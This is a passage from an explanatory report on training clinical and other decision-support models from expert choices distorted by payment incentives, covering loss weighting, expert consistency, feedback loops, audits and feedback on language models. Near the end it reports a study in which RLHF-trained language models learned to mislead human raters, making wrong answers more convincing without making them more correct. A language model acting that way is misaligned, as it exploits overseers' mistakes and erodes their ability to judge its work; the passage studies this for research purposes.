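A developer can also set α by accident. Suppose there are 10,000 preference pairs and 500 outcome pairs, and the software adds up the errors over all of them instead of averaging each kind separately. Outcomes then make up 500 of 10,500 pairs, which is equivalent to setting α to about 0.05. The gap moves from −0.5 to −0.43, and the system still recommends referral. The imbalance is worst for rare kinds of patient. If there are no outcome pairs for a kind of patient, the full incentive remains in the score unless the model generalises from other patients. The model can therefore recommend the right treatment for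 typical patients but still follow the clinic's habit for unusual ones.

### Applying trade-offs after training

Some evidence suggests that building a trade-off into the training loss can make a model worse even when judged by that trade-off. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies this practice in medical AI. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so engineers often train the model with a loss that penalises missed cases more heavily.

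The researchers compared this with a two-step alternative. They first trained the model with an ordinary loss to estimate probabilities, then adjusted its output for the class weights. In each test, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They tried four diseases in chest X-rays and two kinds of object in photographs, with five training runs for each method. The table shows the average advantage of adjusting afterwards. Both measures use the 99-to-1 weights. Weighted loss measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, and classification utility measures the quality of the final classifications.

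| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | None |
| Infiltration (shadows on the lung) | 1.4% | None |
| Cats | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave better probabilities than weighted training every time. In every row except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment had a lower weighted loss than the best run of weighted training. Final decisions improved less, and for two of the diseases they did not improve on average.

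Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a loss does. It determines which answer the model gives for a certain level of risk, and it also determines how much the model gains by learning to estimate the risk better. If q is the true probability of pneumonia, the best output under the 99-to-1 loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

With weighted training, the model outputs 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for a patient with a 50% risk. These outputs are almost the same, so training does little to teach the model to tell the two patients apart. The weights lead to the right choice at any known level of risk, but they make it harder for the model to learn what the risk is. The second step, adjusting the ordinary model's output, is still necessary. When the researchers skipped it, the ordinary model did significantly worse than weighted training.

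The study covers two image datasets and no preference data. The theory also allows exceptions, since the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive to learn near the extremes of probability and might work well where the classes are easy to tell apart. And α trades off two different labels, which isn't quite the same as weighting two kinds of error. Still, the result is a good reason to test separate training before committing to a mixed loss.

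For heart failure, a developer could train one model to predict hospital admissions after each action and another to predict serious side effects. Suppose the models predict 10% admissions and 4% side effects with the drug, and 12% and 1% with referral. If a panel of doctors and patients decides that an admission is three times as bad as a side effect, the drug scores 3 × 10 + 4 = 34 and referral scores 3 × 12 + 1 = 37. Lower is better, so the system recommends the drug. If the panel weights them equally, the drug scores 14 and referral scores 13, so the system recommends referral. The developer can change the weights without retraining either model, and anyone who disagrees with a recommendation can see the weights that led to it.

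The same separation works for preferences. The developer can keep the model of clinicians' choices separate from the outcome models and examine the cases where their results conflict, which a single combined score would hide.

### Subtracting the incentive

When outcome data are scarce but contracts vary, the developer can estimate the incentive and remove it. As in the two-clinic example, the developer models each action's score as V + λb and fits V and λ together, using data from sites or periods with different bonuses. The system then drops the incentive term, λb, and ranks actions by V alone.

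Dropping λb works only if V hasn't learned the incentive's effect during training. Singh and colleagues' reward model takes payer type, contract structure, quality targets and the organisation's capabilities as one block of context. If a neural network for V received that block, it could learn the effect of the bonus, and removing λb would then change very little. V should therefore receive facts about staff and equipment but not the contract.

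Other inputs can stand in for the contract, such as a clinic identifier or a billing code. To check for this, the developer can change only the clinic identifier for a given patient and see whether the ranking on V changes. If it does and the two clinics have similar staff and equipment, V probably still contains some of the incentive. Age is also partly a stand-in, because most Americans get Medicare at 65, but it matters medically too, so the developer can't just delete it.

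Uncertainty in the estimate of λ matters most in close cases. Suppose the developer estimates λ as 1, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, and the bonus for referral is 1.5. The correction is then 1.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. For a patient with a fitted gap of −0.5, V lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so the drug is better throughout the interval. For a patient with a fitted gap of −1.2, V lies between −0.6 and 1.2, so either treatment could be better. The system shouldn't confidently recommend either one for the second patient, but it could show the clinician both.

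The typical cause of failure is still a custom that all the sites share. The custom stays in V, so the corrected score can look less biased than it is.

### Learning from experts where they agree

The designs so far correct experts' choices, but outcomes can be less reliable than those choices. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga et al., 2021) addresses this problem with a method that follows the experts where they are consistent and uses observed outcomes everywhere else.

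They tested it on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether the agency should investigate each report. The county already gave these workers a risk score from a model trained to predict whether the agency would later place the child outside the home. Placement doesn't capture everything the workers care about. A child may be in real danger but stay at home because the family accepts help, and would then be recorded as low-risk. In the journal version, De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "construct gap" for this mismatch between what matters for the decision and what the training label measures.

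The usual way to find out where experts are consistent is to show several of them the same case. Here only one worker assessed each report, so the researchers had to infer consistency from a model trained to predict the workers' decisions. They looked for cases in which one decision was nearly certain according to the model. If the model gives a 97% chance that workers will investigate a certain kind of report, the workers evidently treat such reports alike.

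But the 97% might come from one worker who happened to take most of those calls. One could check by removing each worker's decisions in turn and retraining. If the prediction stays near 97% whoever is missing, it reflects the group, whereas a fall to 60% without one particular worker would mean that it largely reflects that person's habits. Retraining so often is expensive, so De-Arteaga and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate the effect of a record from the model's derivatives. The standard formula for the influence of record i on the prediction for case x is

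influence(i, x) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

Here ∇f(x) is how the prediction changes with the model's parameters, ∇L(i) is how the error on record i changes with them, and H is the curvature of the total training loss. The summed influence of one worker's records measures how much the prediction depends on that worker. The researchers count a case as consistent only if the influence is spread over several workers and most of it moves the prediction in the same direction.

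They then build a new set of labels, a step they call label amalgamation:

label = the expert's decision, if experts are consistent on such cases; otherwise the observed outcome

The table applies this rule to four invented reports, with 1 for high risk and 0 for low.

| Workers' decision | Consistent? | Later placement | Label from outcome | Amalgamated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
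| Investigate | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Investigate | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Don't investigate | Yes | Unknown | None | 0 |

The rule changes the label of the first child, who the workers consistently thought was in danger. It also supplies a label for the last child, whose outcome nobody observed, so it partly addresses the selective labels problem. A final model trained on these labels replaces the one trained on placements alone.

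The paper also describes two variants. A hybrid model keeps separate predictors for expert decisions and outcomes and switches between them according to consistency. A deferral model leaves the consistent cases to the experts and makes predictions only for the rest.

In the hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found high-risk cases that workers had recognised but that the county's training label didn't fully capture. Amalgamation significantly improved precision for these cases, so a larger share of the reports the model flagged were such cases. This supports the claim that experts' decisions contain information missing from the outcome. It is weaker evidence that children would be safer, because nobody has a direct record of how much danger each child was in. Placement and most other events in a child-welfare file are themselves decisions by agencies and courts.

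### When consistency is an inherited habit

The method assumes that experts who consistently make the same decision are probably right. That is reasonable if each of them reached it independently, but if they all learned it from the same institution, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

If every clinician in a group of clinics sent heart-failure patients to cardiology, a model of their decisions would predict referral with near certainty, and no single clinician would influence the prediction much. These cases would pass every consistency test, so the method would label referral as correct and ignore the hospital admissions that might show otherwise.

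De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise the danger and include it in their simulations, where the method did worse when the experts shared a bias.

The method is less likely to treat a moderate incentive as expertise than a strong one. Suppose the developer counts cases as consistent when clinicians make the same choice at least 95% of the time. In the running example, a bonus of 1.5 leads clinicians to refer 62% of patients. This is well below the threshold, so the method uses outcomes and can learn that the drug is better. If the bonus were 4, the gap would be −3 and clinicians would refer 95% of patients, so the method would defer to their choices instead.

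The paper proposes demographic parity as a diagnostic, which means checking whether experts reach a decision equally often for different demographic groups. This is a sensible place to start in child welfare. If workers consistently investigate reports about Black families more often than similar reports about white families, a developer should hesitate before treating that consistency as evidence of expert knowledge. The check isn't conclusive, because groups can differ in actual risk, and equal rates can hide unequal treatment if one group needs more help.

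The check is much less useful for institutional incentives. A clinic that refers 96% of its heart-failure patients may well refer 96% of men, women, Black patients and white patients. It would then have perfect parity while giving all of them the wrong treatment. The check can detect an incentive only if the incentive affects demographic groups differently, for example because one group more often has the insurance that pays for referrals.

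A more suitable check would compare contracts instead of demographic groups. If clinicians refer 96% of similar patients under fee-for-service and 30% under an outcome-based contract, they are consistent only within each contract, and the developer should use outcomes for these patients. If they refer 96% under both, payment is a less likely explanation. The check would miss a custom taught in every medical school or a shortage of pharmacists that affected all the clinics.

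The developer could also examine outcomes for a sample of the consistent cases before discarding them. If the outcomes conflicted with the experts' choices, the conflict would be hard to interpret, because the reason for following the experts is that the outcome measure may be too narrow. If clinicians consistently refer patients who then have more hospital admissions, the referral may be wrong, or it may prevent some harm that admissions data don't record. Clinical trials or a review by doctors from elsewhere can help decide. Where neither is available, the deferral variant is the safest of the three because the clinicians go on deciding as before. Their habit remains uncorrected, but it isn't built into a model that other clinics may use.

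### Choosing a design

The best choice depends mostly on which outcomes the developer can trust and whether the experts work under different incentives.

| Available data | Suitable design | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| One contract; outcomes for a small sample | Preferences with a veto | Test a few patient groups chosen in advance |
| Reliable outcomes for most cases, with severity recorded | Separate outcome models, with trade-offs applied afterwards | Vary the trade-offs and see which recommendations change |
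| Several contracts; few outcomes | Subtract the incentive | Change the clinic identifier and see whether the ranking changes |
| Outcomes that miss part of what matters; experts from several institutions | Follow experts where they are consistent | Require consistency across contracts |
| One contract; no usable outcomes | Don't train on overrides yet | Collect outcomes or add a site |

A weighted sum is harder to recommend. It needs the same data as separate outcome models, and its scores hide the trade-off between outcomes and preferences. It makes most sense when outcomes and preferences measure nearly the same thing and the developer has too little data on each to train two models well. Even then, the developer should train it at several values of α and review any patient whose recommended treatment changes.

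The designs also work well together. A developer with two contracts and some outcomes could subtract the estimated bonus first and then apply a veto by patient group, which might catch a custom that the subtraction missed. Expert consistency can reduce the number of cases the veto has to check, because outcomes are most worth paying to collect where experts agree within a contract but not across contracts.

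A developer with data from only one contract and no usable outcomes can't separate the experts' knowledge from the institution's incentives. In Singh and colleagues' design, a new platform starts with recommendations based on clinical guidelines and moves to learned scores after four to eight weeks. Many outcomes take 90 days or more to observe, so a developer in this position should stay with the guidelines for longer and use the overrides only to find cases for doctors to review.

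## Monitoring a model after deployment

Once a model is in use, it influences the data that developers later use to judge and retrain it. If the model gives a treatment a low score, the system stops recommending it, so clinicians have no recommendation to accept and few patients get the treatment. Developers then lose the evidence that could show the score was wrong.

### A recommendation that disappears

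Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation under value-based payment whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiology. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. The organisation treats 1,000 heart-failure patients a year, of whom 50 need a cardiologist. If those 50 don't see one, 40% of them go into hospital, compared with 20% if they do. Among the other 950, 12% go into hospital whether or not they see a cardiologist.

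In the first year, the system recommends referral for 100 patients, including all 50 who need it. Clinicians reject 80 recommendations and accept 20, of which 15 are for patients who need a cardiologist. They accept all the system's other advice. The developer then retrains the model on these choices. The retrained model scores referral below treatment in primary care, so the system stops recommending referral. In the second year, clinicians refer only five patients, on their own initiative, and all five need it.

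| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals recommended | 100 | 0 |
| Override rate | 8% | 0.5% |
| Patients who need a cardiologist and see one | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Admissions among those 50 | 17 | 19 |
| All admissions | 131 | 133 |

The system has improved by the usual measures. Clinicians almost never override it, the model predicts 99.5% of their choices, and the competence estimates are high and stable because they depend on how well the model predicts each clinician. Singh and colleagues warn that all three measures can look healthy while the system fails an important group of patients. But the same paper treats a clinical area as approximately solved once skilled and less skilled clinicians override at the same low rate, a standard this organisation would meet.

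The admissions don't reveal the problem either. Nine of the 19 in the second year were avoidable, but the total rose by only two, and chance alone would typically change it by about ten. Singh and colleagues add that these admissions would look like ordinary worsening of heart failure, since nothing in the record connects them to a referral the system never recommended.

They also say that no further overrides can occur once the system stops making a recommendation. That is slightly too strong, because the five referrals in the second year were overrides of the new advice. But the model predicted those choices badly, so the clinicians who made them would get lower competence estimates and their referrals would count for less. If the habit is strongest among the most highly rated clinicians, amplification bias makes the recommendation disappear sooner. And when the system merely stops prompting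 clinicians to order a scan, those who don't order one leave no override.

### Acceptance without judgement

Clinicians who accept advice without weighing it, a habit known as automation bias, make the problem worse because each acceptance goes into the record as an endorsement. Suppose clinicians deciding alone would refer 62% of patients and start the drug in 38%. Now suppose half of them accept whatever the system shows, while the other half decide as before.

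If the system recommends referral, clinicians will refer 81% of patients (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62). If it recommends the drug, they will start the drug in 69% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38). In both cases, a model retrained on the record ranks the system's original recommendation first. This helps if the system starts from sound guidelines, as Singh and colleagues propose, but it also preserves any error that enters later.

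They suggest monitoring the entropy of each clinician's responses, which measures how unpredictable they are. For a clinician who accepts a share p of recommendations,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a clinician's accept-or-override decisions is 0.88 bits at an acceptance rate of 70%, 0.29 at 95% and zero at 100%. A low value is a reason to look more closely, but a careful clinician who gets good advice would have one too. Giving clinicians written cases in which some recommendations are wrong is more informative. For a random sample of real patients, the software could also ask for the clinician's own choice before it shows the system's recommendation.

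### Feedback loops in policing

Researchers have studied this kind of loop most closely in predictive policing. The software predicts where crime will occur, the police patrol there, and the crimes they find become training data. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city to estimate drug use independently of police records.

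Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but areas around two largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, despite the two groups' roughly equal estimated drug use. The researchers then assumed that police would observe 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted.

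*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to prove why this happens. One officer visits one of two areas each day, and the chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far. If visits find a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. In a simulation based on two Oakland areas, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

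Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and the reports are accurate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct share. In a clinical record, overrides and acceptances are like discovered crimes because they depend on what the system shows. Hospital admissions are more like reported crimes, although a developer still has to work out which decisions caused them.

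*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports more reassuring results from a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The ethnic mix of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but not after the researchers accounted for the higher crime there.

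The algorithm in that trial used data on burglaries and car thefts, which the public mostly reports, while the Oakland study used drug crimes, which police mostly discover. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system trained on arrests. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased, and because it switched between them from day to day, it couldn't show the effects of retraining the algorithm over years.

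There is less direct evidence from medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the distribution of outcomes in future data. Singh and colleagues say that in their own deployment, some recommendations gradually disappeared because the clinicians who overrode them lacked the skill to carry them out. They give no data on this, and their cardiology example is hypothetical.

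Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If officers visit an area 90% of the time, the developer drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to about the right shares. A developer could similarly give less weight to responses to recommendations that the system shows often. But this can't restore a recommendation that the system never shows, because there are no responses to reweight.

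### Logging and comparing recommendations

To notice that a recommendation has disappeared, the developer needs to log the score of every action the system considered, including those it didn't show. Before releasing a new version, the developer should run last year's cases through it and list the actions it recommends less often. In the cardiology example, this list would show referrals falling from 100 to zero.

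The drop might be justified, for instance by a new drug trial. To find out, the developer can count the patients who meet the guideline criteria for referral but whom the system no longer recommends referring. The developer can also compare the system's recommendations for similar patients at other sites, ideally ones under a different contract. Neither check is conclusive, since guidelines can be out of date and other sites may have the same problem.

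The developer should also report outcomes separately for the patients for whom the old version would have recommended referral. These patients can be found from the log without knowing which of them truly need a cardiologist. In the second year of the example, 25 of these 100 patients are hospitalized, compared with 12% of the others. The higher rate doesn't prove that referral would have helped, because these patients may be sicker. Reports should also cover groups defined by age, race, insurance and distance from the clinic, since a recommendation can disappear for one group while remaining common overall.

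Specialists from outside the organisation could then review a sample of these cases. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* describes such a review of 1,431 patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. An international panel of 38 experts believed that 913 of them (64%) had had some chance of recovery. A developer shouldn't treat those 913 deaths as proof that recovery was impossible. Reviewing suppressed referrals would be quicker and wouldn't expose any patient to a doubtful recommendation.

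### How long sampling takes

Outcomes provide stronger evidence, but to get them the system has to go on showing the suppressed recommendation to some patients' clinicians. Suppose 20% of patients have a serious event under the current recommendation and 10% would have one under the suppressed recommendation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of patients needed in each group is

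n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.20 and their average p̄ = 0.15, n is about 199. If a clinic has 2,000 suitable cases a year and shows the suppressed recommendation in 2% of them, it gets 40 such cases a year and needs about five years to reach 199.

The calculation assumes groups of equal size, but the clinic has far more patients under the current recommendation, and using them all for comparison shortens the wait. The calculation also assumes that clinicians follow every recommendation they see. If they follow the suppressed one only half the time, the event rate falls only to 15% among patients for whom the system shows that recommendation.

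| Comparison group | Clinicians who follow the suppressed recommendation | Cases in which the system must show it | Years at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in size | All | 199 | 5 |
| All other patients | All | 110 | 3 |
| Equal in size | Half | 906 | 23 |
| All other patients | Half | 480 | 12 |

A halving of serious events is also an unusually large effect. Detecting a fall in admissions from 12% to 9% would require 1,600 patients per group, which would take 40 years to collect at 40 cases a year. Ten similar clinics could collect them in four years, and showing the recommendation in 10% of cases instead of 2% would cut the time by a factor of five.

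The system should choose the patients at random, with a known probability, so that their illness doesn't determine which recommendation their clinicians see. That probability could be higher where the system's score is uncertain or conflicts with a guideline. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a similar approach to résumé screening, in which an algorithm favours applicants with high potential upside, including those from groups about which the employer has little data. It selected more applicants from under-represented groups, whereas a conventional algorithm trained only to pick the best predicted candidates selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

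*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives another reason to sample actions rather than always show the highest-scoring one. It shows that retraining a model on its own outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases, and that good calibration limits the amplification. In its experiments with images and text, models whose behaviour resembled sampling were often better calibrated and more stable.

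### Whether to show a low-scored recommendation

One objection is that the patient came for treatment, and the system would show the clinician advice that its own model rates as worse. Leaving the final decision to the clinician is weak protection if the clinician accepts 95% of what appears on the screen.

But leaving the recommendation out can also harm patients, and nobody would notice. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses Hans, an imagined patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery and agree with his family to withdraw life support. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, his doctors can't learn from the mistake. A clinic that suppresses referrals will likewise repeat the same error with later patients.

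Sampling is easiest to defend when competent experts disagree about the best treatment and either choice would be acceptable. It is hard to defend for the heart drug because trials have already shown its benefit. If a model gives that drug a low score for suitable patients, the developer should correct the model rather than spend five years collecting data on admissions. The system must never recommend a treatment that would be dangerous for the patient, such as a drug their kidneys can't tolerate, however useful the data would be.

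Within those limits, the system could show the sampled recommendation beside its usual one and tell the clinician why both appear. Clinicians would then know what they were choosing between, but fewer might follow the sampled recommendation, which would lengthen the study. Randomly varying recommendations to learn about outcomes is research on patients, so an independent ethics committee should review the plan, decide what patients must be told and set a rule for stopping early.

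### When the contract changes

A model can become outdated even if patients and treatments stay the same. In the earlier example, a clinic's referral rate fell from 62% to 27% when a referral bonus ended in July. Suppose the developer retrains the model every month on the previous 12 months of choices. Four months after the bonus ended, the training data still contain slightly more referrals than drug starts, so the model continues to recommend referral. If clinicians accept that advice uncritically, the model's recommendation will take even longer to change.

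Singh and colleagues recommend either retraining on data separated by contract or detecting the change and partly resetting the model. They do not settle how much of the old data remains valid. Using only choices made after July would remove the old bonus's influence but leave little data on rare kinds of patient. A developer who has modelled the bonus separately from the treatment's value to the patient can keep the old estimate of that value and re-estimate only the bonus, provided staff and equipment haven't changed too.

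Each record should include the version of the contract and the date that version took effect, because a contract's quality measures and payment thresholds can change from year to year under the same name, as they do in ACCESS.

### Invented patients and value labels

A developer can test directly for the influence of payment by giving the system written cases with identical clinical facts but different contracts. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) illustrated the idea with the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone. They gave the case to the language model GPT-4 three times, instructing it to take the perspective of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. This demonstration used only one case and did not measure how payment affects recommendations.

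*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) uses a more systematic design, but it varies patients' preferences rather than payment. It presents two vignettes, one about cancer and one about heart disease, with either no stated preference or one of 12 preferences, such as a wish for the safest option. Four language models responded to every combination (2 × 13 × 4 = 104 trials). Each time, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive that treatment was from 1 to 5.

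In every usable trial with a stated preference, the model's response included a claim to have taken the preference into account, but average ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift. The maximum is 4 points, so the correct range is about 13% to 27%, which matches the sensitivity index in his own results. Depending on the model, ratings moved in the expected direction for 62.5% to 100% of the preferences tested. The study used only two vignettes, one run per combination and ratings that the models gave themselves, so it is a better guide to method than to any model's behaviour. It still shows why an auditor should measure a system's recommendation and not rely on the system's explanation of it.

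For a payment audit, the developer would vary the contract and the clinic's resources separately, because a staff shortage can be a good reason to refer a patient. The table shows invented results for one heart-failure patient. Each result is the drug's score minus the referral's score.

| | Pharmacist available | No pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based contract | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Fee-for-service | −0.5 | −1.3 |

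Losing the pharmacist lowers the drug's lead by 0.8 under either contract, which may be medically justified. Switching to fee-for-service lowers it by 1.5 and reverses the recommendation, even though the patient and the clinic's resources are the same. With 25 vignettes, three contracts and two levels of staffing, the audit needs 150 runs, or more if the system's answers vary between runs. The developer should also vary patients' preferences, which ought to influence many recommendations, to check that the test can detect a change.

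The audit can't detect a custom that every clinic in the training data shared, so the developer should also compare the model's answers with those of clinicians and patients from outside those clinics.

Audit results could appear on a public label. A group of doctors, lawyers and other specialists has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, which Basu compares to nutrition labels. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* names Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School as the proposal's lead author. According to Basu, the labels would distinguish values about resources and business models from values about the care of individual patients. A payment audit would supply evidence about the first kind, and tests like Basu's would supply evidence about the second.

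One overall score per model wouldn't be enough. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2, one of Basu's models, rated its advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. Disclosure doesn't make a recommendation lawful, either. Susan Wolf, a co-author of the label proposal, argues in the University of Minnesota Consortium's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights* that evaluators must also check AI systems against patients' established rights. Since retraining can change any of these results, each label should name the version it describes, and the developer should repeat the audit before releasing the next version.

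## Applying the steps to feedback on language models

Developers also train language models on corrections from people who have their own reasons for their choices. Paid raters compare two answers, code reviewers accept or reject AI-written changes, and users click a thumbs-up or rewrite the answer. To follow the steps used for clinicians, a developer would need something like the following for each group.

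| Source | Possible incentive | Outcome to attach | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Pay or continued work that depends on speed or agreement | A slow, independent check of the facts | The same answers under different pay rules |
| Code reviewers | Project conventions; the work of maintaining the code later | Tests, later bugs, the cost of later changes | Similar changes in different projects |
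| Users | Usually none from an employer, but the vendor gains from approval | Whether the advice worked | Ratings before and after the result is known |

Comparing incentives is much easier here than in a clinic. A developer can give the same two answers to hundreds of raters and assign their pay rules at random, so it doesn't need to find similar patients or adjust for severity. Outcomes are harder to get, because hospitals record admissions but nobody normally finds out whether a chatbot's advice about a lease was any good.

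### Error, approval and the employer's rules

Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug over a plainer one that gives the right dose. The preference pair is the same whether she missed the error, liked the answer because it praised her question, or knew the dose was wrong but expected other raters to pick that answer and wanted the bonus her employer pays for agreeing with them.

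Only the bonus is an institutional incentive, and it needs its own remedy. More time or a reference book would correct the error, and a rater who wasn't part of the conversation would be less open to flattery, but the bonus would remain. Time limits are a mixed case because the employer sets them but they cause ordinary errors, so an experiment should vary time and pay separately.

Research on human feedback has concentrated on raters' errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The experiment showed that training can exploit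 raters' mistakes, but it didn't compare employers or pay rules.

Later work has tried to make judging easier. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a "verification gap" between what a model can produce and what its user can check. Their system asks the user small multiple-choice questions before the work starts, though they tested it mostly on simulated users. Other researchers let people see an answer's consequences before judging it.

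### Paid raters

Reporters have described the pressure on raters. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes an account of a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. Six months after she started, her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words. Android Authority reports that Gemini raters had earlier received written instructions to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. A rater with a target for finished tasks would have had a reason to ignore those instructions.

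These accounts don't show that the pressure reached a trained model. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports Google's reply that ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rushed rating might affect how well Google thinks a product works without being used to train a reward model.

Cases where raters are paid to agree are easier to document. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 raters recruited online could earn a bonus worth half their base pay, but only if they gave the expected answer to a hidden check question. The expected answers came from earlier annotators' preferences. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, and it rewards accuracy as long as the earlier annotators were right.

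When most raters are wrong, a bonus for agreement rewards a rater who knows better for giving the wrong answer. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that answer A is correct but thinks 70% of raters would choose B. If the bonus depends on matching one of them, she expects a 70% chance of earning it with B and a 30% chance with A. If everyone reasons this way, agreement between raters rises while accuracy falls. The data will look cleaner to the developer, and a competence weight based on agreement will favour the raters who are best at guessing what others think.

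A small randomised test would be enough. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time under flat pay and 60% under the agreement bonus, a shift of 0.44 in the score gap. About 360 judgements under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though the developer would need more if each rater judged many pairs.

Existing datasets allow rougher comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not, hoping that varied opinions would make up for less checking. But the two projects also differed in their prompts and models. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, came through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. At Scale AI, pay depends on the project, the required skills and the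 local cost of living. A developer could compare the two groups' choices, but only on similar tasks in the same language.

The developer could make that comparison by fitting a separate, readable reward for each group. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) score answers on eight named features, including length and helpfulness, and learn different weights for different audiences. If one vendor's raters rewarded length much more than the other's, the developer could look for the reason in the raters' instructions. The paper's demonstrations came from a language model, so they provide no evidence about raters.

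There is therefore little direct evidence of an employer's influence on raters. The press accounts describe pressure without measuring its effect on ratings, and the bonus experiment measured annotation quality but not what a reward model learned from the annotations.

### Code reviewers

There is much more data on code review because open-source projects make their decisions in public. An AI coding agent proposes a change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests from 582 repositories (where projects keep their code), in which six agents tried to make software faster. Of the 1,105 that had closed, 57% were merged.

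The best predictor of whether a repository merged an agent's pull request was how often it had merged agents' pull requests before. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of the earlier ones merged 33% of the ones studied, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. The difference is about 2.4 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 for the referral bonus in the heart-failure example. The study is observational, and agents may have sent weaker fixes to the repositories with low merge rates. But the pattern held after Qi and colleagues accounted for the agent, the size of the change and the type of problem.

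A pooled reward model could easily score this willingness as quality. Suppose the log-odds of a merge equal the fix's quality plus the repository's willingness. A fix with quality 0.5 has a 38% chance of a merge in a repository with willingness −1, while a worse fix, with quality 0, has an 82% chance in a repository with willingness 1.5. If the developer compares only fixes sent to the same repository, willingness cancels, just as a bonus paid for both treatments did. This loses data, since only 74 of the 502 repositories with closed fixes had both merged and rejected some.

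Pooling fixes from different agents can also mislead a reward model about style. Rejected fixes had a median description of 271 words, compared with 97 for merged ones, so a reward model might learn to prefer short descriptions. But the three agents that wrote most of the fixes differ in how much they typically write. OpenAI's Codex writes about 40 words and gets merged most often, while Copilot and Devin write 250 to 400. Within each agent's work, the length of the description made no difference to whether a fix was merged.

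Maintainers still showed one preference within repositories. In 50 of the 74, merged fixes deleted more old code relative to what they added than unmerged fixes did. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same agent and repository, and asked which fix it would merge. In 33 pairs, it picked the fix that maintainers had merged, usually because that fix was easier to read or added less machinery. Maintainers' choices within a project therefore seem to follow something visible in the code, which could be good engineering or a custom that the model had also learned from public code.

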